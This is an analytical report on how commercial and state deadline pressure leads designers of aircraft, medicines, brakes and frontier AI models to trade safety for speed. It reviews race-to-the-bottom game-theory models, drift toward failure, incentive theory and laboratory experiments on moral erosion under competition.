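# Corporate and State Pressure on the Designers of Powerful Technology: When Safety Is Traded for Speed

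## What is claimed, and how pressure reaches a designer

Companies and governments that commission powerful technology, whether aircraft, medicines or artificial intelligence (AI), usually want it sooner and cheaper than its builders would choose. This puts designers and managers under pressure to meet schedule, cost or output targets, which safety researchers call production pressure. Many of these researchers think safety work is often cut back as a result, and writers on AI have applied the idea to the companies that train the most capable AI models.

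In an invented case, an engineer at a train brake manufacturer has to deliver a new brake controller on Friday. In one of forty runs in a cold chamber, the brake responded half a second late. Repeating the runs would take nine days. The railway's contract carries a penalty for each day of delay, and a rival firm is bidding for the next order. The engineer and her manager attribute the late response to a faulty sensor, ship the controller on Friday and schedule the repeat runs for the following month.

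The safety margin at stake is the distance that designers and operators keep between the way a system works and the point at which it fails. For the brake, it is the gap between its slowest response and the response at which a train would overrun a signal. If the firm ships on Friday, it will not know how wide that gap is, though shipping then does not necessarily narrow it.

### Three claims in one

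The complaint that haste makes technology dangerous contains three claims: designers are under pressure, the pressure changes their decisions, and those changes cause harm. Proving one of these claims does little to prove the other two.

Pressure is the easiest to document. In the invented case, the penalty clause and the delivery date are enough. It is harder to establish how much pressure there is and whether it is rising. In his doctoral dissertation, *Production Pressure in Complex Socio-Technical Systems*, Hashemian (2024) found that existing methods do not measure it well in real time. He built an hourly measure for traffic control on the Belgian rail network that compares efficiency with safety-related results. This suits controllers, whose work yields results every hour, but the consequences of a designer's decision may take years to appear. Hashemian also describes production pressure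 as a drive for output that often comes at the expense of safety, which puts part of the conclusion into the definition. The narrower definition above leaves open whether safety suffers.

To show that pressure changed the decision, we have to know what the engineer would have done without the penalty clause or the rival. Perhaps she had suspected the sensor for weeks and would have shipped whatever the deadline. For the pressure to have caused harm, the brake must also respond late in service, when a train is too close to its signal, and for a reason that the nine days of testing would have exposed.

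The loss of the American submarine USS *Scorpion* shows how easy it is to assume, without proof, that a decision made under pressure caused harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI builders could learn from past disasters, reports that the US Navy cut safety-critical work from the submarine's planned overhaul to return it to service faster under the operational demands of the Cold War. The *Scorpion* was later lost. This account is good evidence that pressure changed the Navy's decision, but it doesn't establish that the missing work caused the loss, only that the loss came afterward.

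The usual argument about AI combines all three claims. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue that companies race to be first to market, that developers who follow rigorous safety procedures are slower and risk losing out, and that even those who want to take care are likely to follow the rest. This is a race to the bottom, in which each party cuts back on safety because it expects its rivals to do so. As evidence that such competition ends in disaster, they mostly use cases from older industries, such as the Boeing 737 MAX, which they describe briefly and without testing other explanations.

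There are other explanations. The brake firm may not have known that cold slows the valve. The engineer may have misread the log. Or she may have reasonably accepted the risk, having judged correctly that half a second lay well inside the margin and that the old brakes still on the trains were worse. Kroll and colleagues themselves give examples that mention no deadline. The Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine of the 1980s, killed and injured patients, and people discounted the incidents because they were overconfident in its design. A more recent machine-learning model for allocating health care used past spending to estimate how ill patients were, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the American system spends less. Its developers missed this even though they were worried about bias.

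Kroll and colleagues seem undecided about whether disasters more commonly come from ignoring known hazards or from failing to foresee them. They open by claiming that the hazards behind famous disasters were well known beforehand and that organisations failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. Later they adopt the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system. Both explanations can hold, for different accidents or for different people in the same one. Haste can also produce ignorance, since a team that skips a test never learns what the test would have found. Designers' ignorance of a hazard therefore does not rule out pressure as a cause, because they might have discovered the hazard if they had been given more time.

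Hindsight makes this worse. In the influential paper *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pointed out that workers almost never follow rules to the letter, because the people who write them cannot foresee local conditions. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find somebody who broke a rule, and they blame human error. The same caution applies to deadlines, though Rasmussen does not make that point. Nearly every project has a deadline, so anyone who looks for schedule pressure before an accident will nearly always find some.

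### From investors and ministers to the engineer's desk

Rasmussen pictured the control of a hazardous process as a ladder, with government at the top, then regulators and industry associations, then the company, its managers, its staff, and the process itself at the bottom. Objectives are general at the top. People at each level translate them into their own terms, and there are more ways to meet them at each level down. For example, a board wants growth, so a division gets a revenue target and a project manager gets a deadline. An engineer left with nine days too few for the work may then drop a test without anyone having ordered it.

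Investors press mainly through budgets and growth targets, and customers through delivery dates and penalties. Managers also infer deadlines from what rivals do. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that a race had started. Hendrycks and colleagues quote an internal email in which another Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things the company could fix later. Inside the firm, much of the pressure comes through promotion. Kroll and colleagues note that the goals technology companies set for their teams reward releases and growth, while the people who review safety have no veto. An engineer who prevents an accident has nothing to show for it, unlike one who ships a product on time.

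Kroll and colleagues write that when problems delay a project, organisations often make up the lost time by cutting safety margins. This is plausible from the order of the schedule alone, since final tests come near the end and every earlier delay leaves less time for them.

Pressure can also cause an accident without any single decision looking reckless. Rasmussen traced the 1987 capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge to causes that included equipment added by a shipyard, overloaded trucks, excess passengers, a berth of a different design and an operations department pressing for time. People in separate departments had each economised in their own area, and none could see how the others had affected the ship's stability. Pressure also reaches those who oversee builders and operators. In Rasmussen's analysis of shipping accidents, shipowners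 influenced the classification societies, which check whether vessels meet technical standards, and a depressed market in the 1980s made insurers and national authorities a weaker check.

### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

In AI, this report is mainly about frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest level of capability. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives the term a legal meaning. According to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, the bill applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

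Developers train a model on data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they have to find out afterwards what it can do. In tests called model evaluations, they set the model tasks, such as breaking into a computer network or giving advice on making a pathogen, and record how often it succeeds. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international expert review, lists as one difficulty that evaluations before release do not always predict how a model behaves in the world. Kroll and colleagues add that a good score describes only the model, while accidents come from the whole arrangement of software, users and organisations around it.

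A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards before training or release continues. At least 12 companies had one by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Most are voluntary, and they describe what developers intend to do.

An evaluation under such a framework is much like the nine-day brake series. It takes time, often close to a launch, and its result may postpone the launch. But the company that wants the release also wrote the framework, and it usually runs the tests and judges the results. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) does little to change this. Analysts for the State Assembly called the bill a very light-touch approach that relies on transparency, and its text states that collective safety will depend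 in part on developers taking due care.

### When the pressure comes from a state

A government can press designers as a customer, as an employer or as the maker of the rules. The American military's AI strategy of January 2026 (Department of War, 2026) is an unusually detailed example of pressure from a customer. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put the latest AI models into use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Leaders of the seven flagship projects must report every month on speed of deployment. Hegseth named testing, evaluation and certification among the areas in which officials must eliminate "blockers", and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether the tests themselves are blockers or only the delays around them. He also gave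 officials 180 days to write a clause allowing "any lawful use" into the department's contracts for AI services.

These terms put pressure on different people. The 30-day rule affects whoever has to check a model for military use after its release, and it favours suppliers who can deliver updates quickly, but it does not tell a developer when to release a model. The "any lawful use" clause puts pressure on the developer directly, because a company that forbids certain military uses must drop the prohibition or risk losing the sale. By February, Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) had set out the practical implications for contractors, which is one step in turning a minister's statement into part of a product plan.

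Corporate and state pressure differ in who sets the deadline, who bears the loss and who can refuse. A company's executives set their own date, even if they feel forced into it by the market, and they can move it if they accept lost revenue. A supplier to a state works to an official's date, perhaps for reasons the supplier never learns. A company that sells something dangerous may pay damages or go bankrupt, though its customers and bystanders suffer the injuries. Officials seldom face anything like bankruptcy, and the loss they fear most is defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues use made-up figures to illustrate the effect, suggesting that leaders who see a 99 per cent chance of losing a war if they hold back may accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. No product launch carries stakes of that kind, which is a reason to expect state pressure to be harder to resist when a government believes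 it is in a race.

Refusal is possible in both settings, since an engineer can resign and a company can turn down a contract. But a state can also make refusal harder and change the check itself, as the board with power to waive requirements shows. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 lets the government end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. States do not always favor speed, however. An executive order from the same month provides for developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for independent review before release.

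### What speed is worth

Trading safety for speed can be the right decision, because patients go without a new medicine while it is being tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug would save 1,000 lives a year and that one more trial would delay it by six months. The delay would lead to 500 deaths. If the trial has a one in twenty chance of catching a defect that would otherwise kill 4,000 people, it would save 200 lives on average, and the company should skip it. If the chance is one in five, the trial would save 800 on average, and the company should run it. The break-even point is one in eight.

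Every skilled occupation makes trade-offs like this. *Production Pressure and Anesthesia Professionals* (Prielipp, 2020) cites the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's principle that gaining efficiency always means losing some thoroughness, and vice versa. Rasmussen argued that wider margins are not always safer, because excessive margins tend to decay unpredictably under pressure, so working close to a visible boundary may be safer than working far from an invisible one. Regulators face a similar trade-off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

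A trade-off becomes a fault when pressure leads managers to ignore a warning they would otherwise have heeded, adjust their risk estimate to suit the deadline, or push the loss onto people who had no say. In his memorandum, Hegseth makes a trade-off openly. He instructs the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not quite do what their users intend. He may be right, but the memorandum contains no estimate of either risk, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone weighed them.

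### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can show that cutting safety would benefit a developer under stated assumptions about competitors, but not how often real competitors meet those assumptions. Experimenters can test whether pressure changes choices by assigning it at random, though usually among volunteers with little to lose. Statistical studies can link pressure to harm across many firms or products, including those where nothing went wrong, but rushed projects may differ from unhurried ones in other ways, such as funding or difficulty. Official inquiries give the most direct evidence of the decision itself, because investigators can often demand documents and question witnesses. However, they mostly begin after an accident and rarely examine projects that were just as rushed but came to no harm. Staff surveys measure the pressure people feel, and an engineer who feels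 pressed may still run every test. Published records from AI companies contain real, dated decisions, but the companies choose much of what to publish and seldom disclose what they would have done with more time.

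## Formal models of races, incentives and shrinking margins

In a race to the bottom, every party may act sensibly, given what it expects the others to do. Modellers can use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, to work out how far such a race goes and what would stop it. Their answers depend heavily on what they assume about winning, and some reverse when an assumption changes.

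### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assumed would be extremely powerful. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and some maximum µ equally likely. It then picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. The outcome depends only on the winner's safety level *s*, with the AI succeeding with probability *s* and causing a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

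The maximum capability, µ, sets how much capability counts compared with cutting corners. If µ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as it would by going from least to most capable. If µ is 10, dropping every precaution gains it a tenth as much as that rise in capability would.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much the team dislikes a rival's win. A team does not mind who succeeds if *e* = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

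Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. A team can be unsure of its own capability because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, AI researchers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. The Nash equilibrium is the pair of safety levels at which neither team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose both have chosen *s*, so each wins half the time, and one considers lowering its level by a tiny amount ε.

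- Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*. The expected gain is therefore ε*es*/µ.
- Half the time it would have won anyway, and now its AI is less safe by ε. The expected loss is ε/2.

The team stops cutting safety when gain and loss are equal, at *es*/µ = 1/2. That gives *s* = µ/(2*e*), or total safety if this value exceeds 1.

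With µ = 1 and *e* = 0.8, each team settles at a safety level of 0.625 and expects a payoff of 0.375, and the chance of disaster is 37.5 per cent. If both teams took every precaution, a safety level of 1, each would expect 0.6 with no risk of disaster. But each would then have an incentive to cut safety, because a team that drops to 0.9 while its rival stays at 1 wins 59.5 per cent of the time and raises its expected payoff to about 0.617. Safety does not fall all the way to zero, because cuts below 0.625 no longer benefit the team that makes them. A cut from 0.625 to 0.525, for example, would lower its payoff to 0.363.

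The safety level a team chooses depends on what it knows about its rival. With one rival, a team that knows only its own capability, *c*, chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so weak teams take the biggest risks. When both teams know each other's capabilities, the more capable team only has to set its safety level, *s*, low enough that undercutting it isn't worthwhile. If its lead is Δ, the rival would have to go below *s* − Δ to win, and prefers to accept defeat, worth (1 − *e*)*s*, as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. At an enmity of 0.8, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.75 with a lead of 0.6, but only 0.25 with a lead of 0.2.

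The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.8, µ = 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.8, µ = 1 | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.4, µ = 1 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.8, µ = 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer. Adding teams makes it more dangerous when capabilities are either completely unknown or completely public. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams raises the risk when µ is low but reduces it when µ is high, because the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak and reckless. At µ = 10 and *e* = 0.8, increasing the number of teams from two to five cuts the risk from 1.1 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

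Armstrong and colleagues state in their abstract that, surprisingly, danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Danger does increase when teams go from knowing nothing to knowing something, but it does not always increase further when private knowledge becomes public, as the first three rows of the table show. The body of their paper acknowledges this exception.

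### What rivals learn about each other

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, even if it scores 0.501 and its rival 0.500. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that rule with one that allows for luck. A team's chance of beating its rival depends on its lead multiplied by a number *m*, the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a team wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if *m* is 10 and 99 per cent if *m* is 50. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

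Learning about a rival then has two opposing effects. Teams that discover they are far apart take fewer risks, since the trailing team gains little by cutting corners and the leader has little to fear. If they discover they are close, they cut safety drastically, since a small cut could decide the outcome. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In a simulated race with high enmity (0.9) and µ at 1.44, openness was more dangerous than secrecy only when *m* was above about 6. Below that, a small cut in safety gains a team so little that even closely matched rivals become more careful, while under secrecy weak teams keep taking risks because they don't know they are too far behind to win.

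Risk generally rises with decisiveness, regardless of what the teams know. Developers should therefore be less tempted to cut safety on a new kind of technology, where nobody is sure which approach will work, than in the final stretch of a well-understood one. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that hype can do harm, because developers who wrongly believe that progress is rapid and certain may give up safety for an advantage that doesn't exist.

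Emery-Xu and colleagues offer a historical case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles without offering proof, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly instead of giving up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's four. This fits the claim that a state takes more risk when it thinks it is behind but cannot be sure. The evidence is weak, however, because there is only one case for each combination, the modellers chose the cases, and the number of missiles built is a poor measure of how carefully they were built.

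Their other change to the 2013 model, which assumes that the losing team also runs dangerous tests along the way, reduces safety. Precautions slow a team down as much as before, but even if the team wins, they determine only part of how safe the outcome is, so the team takes fewer of them. With two equally matched teams in the first example above, sharing responsibility for safety equally between winner and loser would lower the equilibrium safety level from 0.625 to 0.375.

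### When safer technology adds risk

Teams in these models act once, with whatever capability they have. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time and can choose to wait. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may advance one level in each period. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or hold off. The most powerful version is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and runs no risk.

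Making the powerful version of a technology safer sometimes increases the danger, because a state that had held back now decides to deploy it. Economists call this risk compensation. If using a weapon carries a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe and nobody dares to use it, the actual risk is zero. If that chance is halved, someone may use the weapon, and the actual risk then rises to 15 per cent.

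Stafford and colleagues work through an example with one state ahead, fairly low enmity (0.3) and a 5 per cent risk for the weaker version. When the powerful version carries a risk of less than about 17 per cent, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard can hold back. Above 20 per cent, the leader can too. An engineer who lowers the risk from just above 20 per cent to just below it therefore raises the total chance of disaster. These are best-case figures, because the model often allows several equilibria and the example uses the safest.

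Better safety technology reliably helps once the powerful version is safe enough that both states would already deploy it at every stage, because further improvements can't lead either state to deploy it when it otherwise wouldn't. States with high enmity reach that point sooner, since they accept a larger risk to avoid losing, so safety research is more likely to help when the rivalry is bitter. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back small safety advances until they add up to a large one. This would be hard to do, because researchers would have to know roughly where their technology stood relative to thresholds that nobody has measured outside the model.

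The model's results for close races also differ from those of the 2013 model. When enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology still has a decent chance of winning, the laggard gambles on it. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so the danger falls. When the laggard is hopelessly behind or does not much mind losing, it stays out of the race, and catching up increases the danger. The difference comes largely from the option to wait and learn, which teams in the 2013 model do not have. Whether a narrow lead is dangerous therefore depends partly on whether developers have time to learn.

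### Promises between rivals

Rivals might also promise each other to be careful. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) tested such promises in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using an evolutionary model in which players copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating the best reply. Pairs of developers race towards a large prize over about 100 rounds. In each round a safe player gives up some payoff and moves one step. In their main example an unsafe player gives up nothing and moves 1.5 steps, but may lose everything in a disaster.

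The prize is so large that the costs and earnings along the way hardly matter. Two unsafe players finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so on average they do better as long as the risk of disaster is below 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 per cent. But an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe play spreads as long as the risk is below 1 − 1/4.5, or 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, the players would all be better off safe, but they become unsafe by copying one another.

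Punishing everyone who takes risks can help in that middle range. Below 33 per cent, it also suppresses fast work that would leave the players better off, and a regulator may not know which range applies. Han and colleagues therefore let players choose whether to pledge to be safe. Players who pledge and then cheat are punished by being slowed down, while those who openly refuse to pledge are not punished.

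The pledge changes behaviour because the successful players act safely only with partners who have also pledged, so a developer who refuses has no careful rival to outrun. In the simulations, risk-taking survived where it benefited the players and became rarer in the middle range, whether the other player or an outside institution punished cheats. Some cheats remained when punishment hurt the punisher and had little effect on the cheat. A company's public promise is not a commitment in this sense if the company can drop it without penalty.

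The 33 per cent threshold should be interpreted cautiously too, because it includes only the racers' gains and losses. If each disaster also did outsiders harm equal to the player's share of the prize, the threshold would fall to 17 per cent. The greater the harm to outsiders, the fewer cases count as "over-regulation".

### Paying for what can be counted

A company can trade safety for speed even without a rival. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, asked why employers so often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and employees respond strongly to incentives. Part of their answer is that most jobs contain several tasks, and employers can measure some much better than others. Effort is limited, so rewarding the tasks that are easier to measure draws effort away from the others.

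Suppose an engineer at the brake firm works 40 hours a week for a salary and does not mind how she divides them. Her manager asks for 25 hours on delivery and 15 on safety tests. An hour of delivery is worth $100 to the firm, and each of those 15 hours of testing is worth $150 in accidents avoided, so her week is worth $4,750.

The firm now adds a bonus of $20 for each hour's worth of finished delivery work. Testing earns no bonus because nobody can easily tell a thorough test from a cursory one, so each hour she spends on it costs her $20 in lost bonus. She moves all 15 of her testing hours to delivery and works five more. The firm gets 45 hours of delivery worth $4,500, pays $900 in bonuses and is left with $3,600. Delivery rises by 80 per cent, but the firm is $1,150 a week worse off, although the loss will not appear in its accounts until a brake fails.

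A bigger bonus would not get the employee to resume testing. A bonus for the number of tests would not help either if she can run many easy ones. The firm could drop the bonus and pay only a salary, the fixed wage that Holmstrom and Milgrom set out to explain. It could also split the job, paying one employee a bonus for delivery and another a salary for testing. That only works if the tester does not report to a manager whose own bonus depends on the delivery date.

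The engineer in this example is more motivated by money than most. Professional pride or fear of blame would preserve some of the 15 hours of safety work, but how many would have to be measured. The theory predicts only that a delivery bonus will shift her time away from safety work, and that the shift will be larger where safety work is harder to see.

### Drift towards an unseen boundary

Rasmussen's 1997 paper describes how people can lose their safety margin without anyone noticing, unlike the engineer who knows she has dropped the tests. The paper, which is also the source of the hierarchy running from government down to the hazardous process, models daily work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond the first, the firm goes bankrupt; beyond the second, staff have more work than they can bear; and beyond the third, the system fails.

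Within that space people constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random movements of molecules in a gas. But managers favour cheaper variations and staff favour easier ones, so the changes soon stop being random. Work moves away from the first two boundaries, which everyone can notice, and towards the third, which may be invisible until someone crosses it.

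Suppose the brake firm once ran 40 cold-chamber tests on each design, and 20 is the fewest that will catch the slow valve. Every year someone finds a sensible way to cut the number by a tenth. After six years the firm runs 21 tests, has never had an accident, and can cite six successful cuts to justify the next. The seventh cut takes it to 19. Nobody decided to halve the tests, and each manager could truthfully say that the change was small and the safety record excellent. When a group comes to accept such departures from its own standard, Diane Vaughan calls it the normalisation of deviance.

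Backup systems make the boundary harder to see. If the train has a second brake, neglecting the main brake causes no accident until someone, perhaps in another department, neglects the second one too. Rasmussen accepted that safety campaigns counter the pressure from cost and workload, but that pressure is constant, so a campaign's effect lasts only as long as the campaign. He put more hope in making the boundary visible and teaching people to work near it.

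His model consists of a diagram and an argument, with no equation that could be tested. This makes it easy to apply to any accident afterwards, and its supporters can always claim that an organisation with a clean record is still drifting towards failure. To test the model, a researcher would need to measure how close the work was to failure at several dates before anything went wrong, and check whether that margin shrank faster when budgets tightened.

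The drift model and the race models call for different remedies. Teams in the race models know exactly what risk they are taking, so a penalty or a better prize for coming second changes their choice. A penalty has much less effect on managers in the drift model, who believe that 19 tests are enough.

### Races in which safety pays

In the 2013 model, one winner takes the whole prize. If the runner-up also gets something, such as a share of the market, losing is less painful, which has the same effect as lower enmity. In the two-team example with µ = 1 and no information, both teams choose total safety if losing to a successful rival is worth at least half as much as winning. Firms that expect to sell alongside each other for years therefore have less incentive to cut safety than states that each fear permanent domination by the other.

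The model also leaves out liability. A winner whose AI causes a disaster loses its prize but pays nothing for the damage to others. If a court makes it pay an extra amount *L*, measured as a fraction of the prize, the same balancing of gain and loss gives a safety level of [*L* + µ(1 + *L*)/2]/(*e* + *L*). In the example with an enmity of 0.8, a penalty of 0.25 raises safety from 0.625 to 0.83, and a penalty of 0.6 raises it to 1. The penalty has this effect only if the firm expects to be caught and has the money to pay. A start-up that would go bankrupt long before paying in full can ignore most of the penalty, and courts could not collect it after a catastrophe that destroyed them.

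Having to bear its own losses is not enough by itself to stop a developer from taking risks with safety if it badly wants to avoid losing the race. Stafford and colleagues reran their model with disasters that mainly hurt the state responsible, and their main results held.

Reputation works like a penalty that customers impose. Suppose the brake firm saves $2 million by skipping tests but would lose $30 million in future orders if the railway found out. If the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, the expected loss is $1.5 million and the firm gains by skipping the tests. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is $3 million, so it runs them. Reputation is a weaker deterrent when failures are rare, since a careless firm may go many years without one. It does not deter a developer that expects a single race to settle everything, because that developer has no future orders to lose.

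The most important assumption may be that safety always slows a team down. Testing can save time by finding a fault before engineers build other parts around it, and customers can place more orders with a careful team. Suppose that a team recovers, from either source, a fraction *r* of the ground it loses by taking precautions. Cutting safety by ε then improves its score by only (1 − *r*)ε, and the equilibrium becomes *s* = µ/[2*e*(1 − *r*)]. In the running example, recovering 20 per cent raises safety from 0.625 to 0.78, and recovering 37.5 per cent is enough for total safety.

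If they more than make it up, so that *r* is above 1, the more careful team is also ahead. Competition then improves safety, even among firms that care only about winning. The railway could bring this about by asking for the cold-chamber results with every bid and paying more for a wider margin, so that having a rival would give a firm a reason to run the nine days of tests instead of skipping them.

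This works only if the railway can see the margin directly. If it sees only a certificate written by the manufacturer, the manufacturer can skip the tests and still collect the reward. This is the bonus problem again, with the customer in place of the employer. When buyers cannot judge safety themselves, a regulator can do it for them. Han and colleagues note that a vaccine developer can profit only after showing the authorities that its product is safe, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually deploy its product and profit without that step.

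Buyers also pay mainly for their own protection. A hospital choosing an AI model has good reason to pay more for one that gives fewer wrong answers about its patients. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to design a pathogen, because nearly all the benefit goes to people not party to the sale. Competition for customers can therefore make a product safer for its buyers without reducing the risk to everyone else.

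## Laboratory experiments on safety under competition

Race models assume that people who would gain by cutting safety will cut it. Experimenters can test this assumption, but few have varied the amount of competition. They have mostly varied what participants believed their job was, whether participants decided alone or in a market, how large the risk was, and how an earlier gamble had turned out.

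### A board of directors and a dangerous drug

Panalba was a real antibiotic, made by the American company Upjohn, that combined several drugs in a fixed ratio. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences and its research council unanimously recommended that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ban it. Upjohn got a court injunction against the FDA and applied political pressure. It had to take Panalba off the American market in March 1970 but continued to sell it abroad.

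The management scholar J. Scott Armstrong, in *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (1977), who is not the Armstrong of the 2013 race model, turned the episode into a role-play. Seven people played Upjohn's board at an emergency meeting in August 1969. Their briefing described a drug that had been on sale for 13 years, brought in 12 per cent of the company's American income and caused an estimated 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year. Rivals sold equally good drugs at about the same price without the serious side effects, and bad publicity was very unlikely to hurt Upjohn's other products. The board had 45 minutes to choose one of five options:

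- recall the drug at once and destroy it
- stop making it but sell the remaining stock
- stop advertising it but supply doctors who asked for it
- go on marketing it until a ban took effect
- go on marketing it and take legal and political action to prevent a ban

None of the 57 groups in the control condition recalled the drug, and 79 per cent chose to fight the ban. Armstrong also described the case in a questionnaire to 71 managers, students and faculty members, telling them that Upjohn had fought the ban. Of these, 97 per cent called the decision irresponsible, and 2 per cent said they would have made it themselves as chairman.

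In other versions he changed the board's understanding of its duty. Some groups read that the board had resolved to serve the shareholders. Others read that it had resolved to consider everyone with a stake in the firm, including customers and employees. In a third version, members represented those interests directly.

| Version of the board | Groups | Fought the ban | Chose a middle option | Recalled the drug |
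|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty stated (control) | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Serves shareholders | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Serves all interests | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Members represent all interests | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

Of the 116 groups in the last two rows, 22 per cent fought the ban. All 116 also saw Armstrong's invented estimates of what each option would cost shareholders, customers and employees. In these estimates, fighting the ban instead of recalling the drug saved shareholders $16 million and cost customers $33.8 million in deaths and illness. Showing the same estimates to groups with no stated duty did not make them more likely to give up the drug, and neither did changing the stated duty without showing the estimates.

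The materials steered the control groups toward fighting the ban. Three of the seven members started out in favour of the drug, and the president's instructions named a judge who was willing to block the FDA, so the groups that fought the ban were accepting a plan they had been given. The boards with representatives of all interests had fewer defenders of the drug, because Armstrong had replaced four company insiders with people who held no shares. This bias cannot be the whole explanation, though, since the traditional boards did almost as well once they were told to serve everyone and shown the costs.

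Nearly 2,000 people in ten countries took part between 1972 and 1977, mostly management students, along with some managers on training courses. They had no money at stake. Thirty-three people ran the sessions, and the groups Armstrong ran himself chose much as the others did, so the result does not seem to depend on him. But every board had a profitable drug and a 45-minute limit, so the study cannot measure the effect of commercial or time pressure. It does give good evidence that people who read the same facts choose differently when they have a different idea of their job.

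### Real harm, and what someone else would do

*Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) tested decisions that caused real harm, whereas the harm to patients in the Panalba role-play was imaginary. Students at the University of Bonn could take €10 and let a laboratory mouse die, or refuse the money and save it. The mice were surplus animals that a laboratory would otherwise have killed. Of the students who decided alone, 46 per cent took the money. In another version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In these pairs, 72 per cent of sellers accepted €10 or less, as did 76 per cent in a larger market with several buyers and sellers. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

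Other economists disputed the comparison because students who decided alone chose once, while the traders bargained over several rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, reproduced the gap but found that repeated choices lowered moral standards even without a market. If they are right, the experiment is weaker evidence about competition than it first seemed. It may still matter for safety, because a manager tempted to drop a test usually faces the same temptation on the next project.

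A much larger study found a weaker effect. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams to design experiments on the question and ran 45 of the designs online with about 18,000 participants. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral. The effect varied so much between designs that any single experiment, including the one with the mice, is a poor guide to its size.

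Competition also lets people justify going ahead on the grounds that someone else will if they don't. Bartling and Özdemir (2023) tested this replacement excuse in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*. Participants could take a selfish action, and in some conditions another participant could take it if they declined. Having a possible replacement made participants more inclined to act selfishly when no social norm clearly condemned the action, but made no difference when one did.

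A related experiment with mice is less reassuring. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) put participants in groups of eight and had eight mice killed if even one member chose to take money. More people took the money than when each decided alone about one mouse, and the same happened in a second experiment with charitable donations. Many people presumably disapprove of killing mice for money, so either that norm was too weak or norms do not always overcome the excuse that one's own choice makes no difference.

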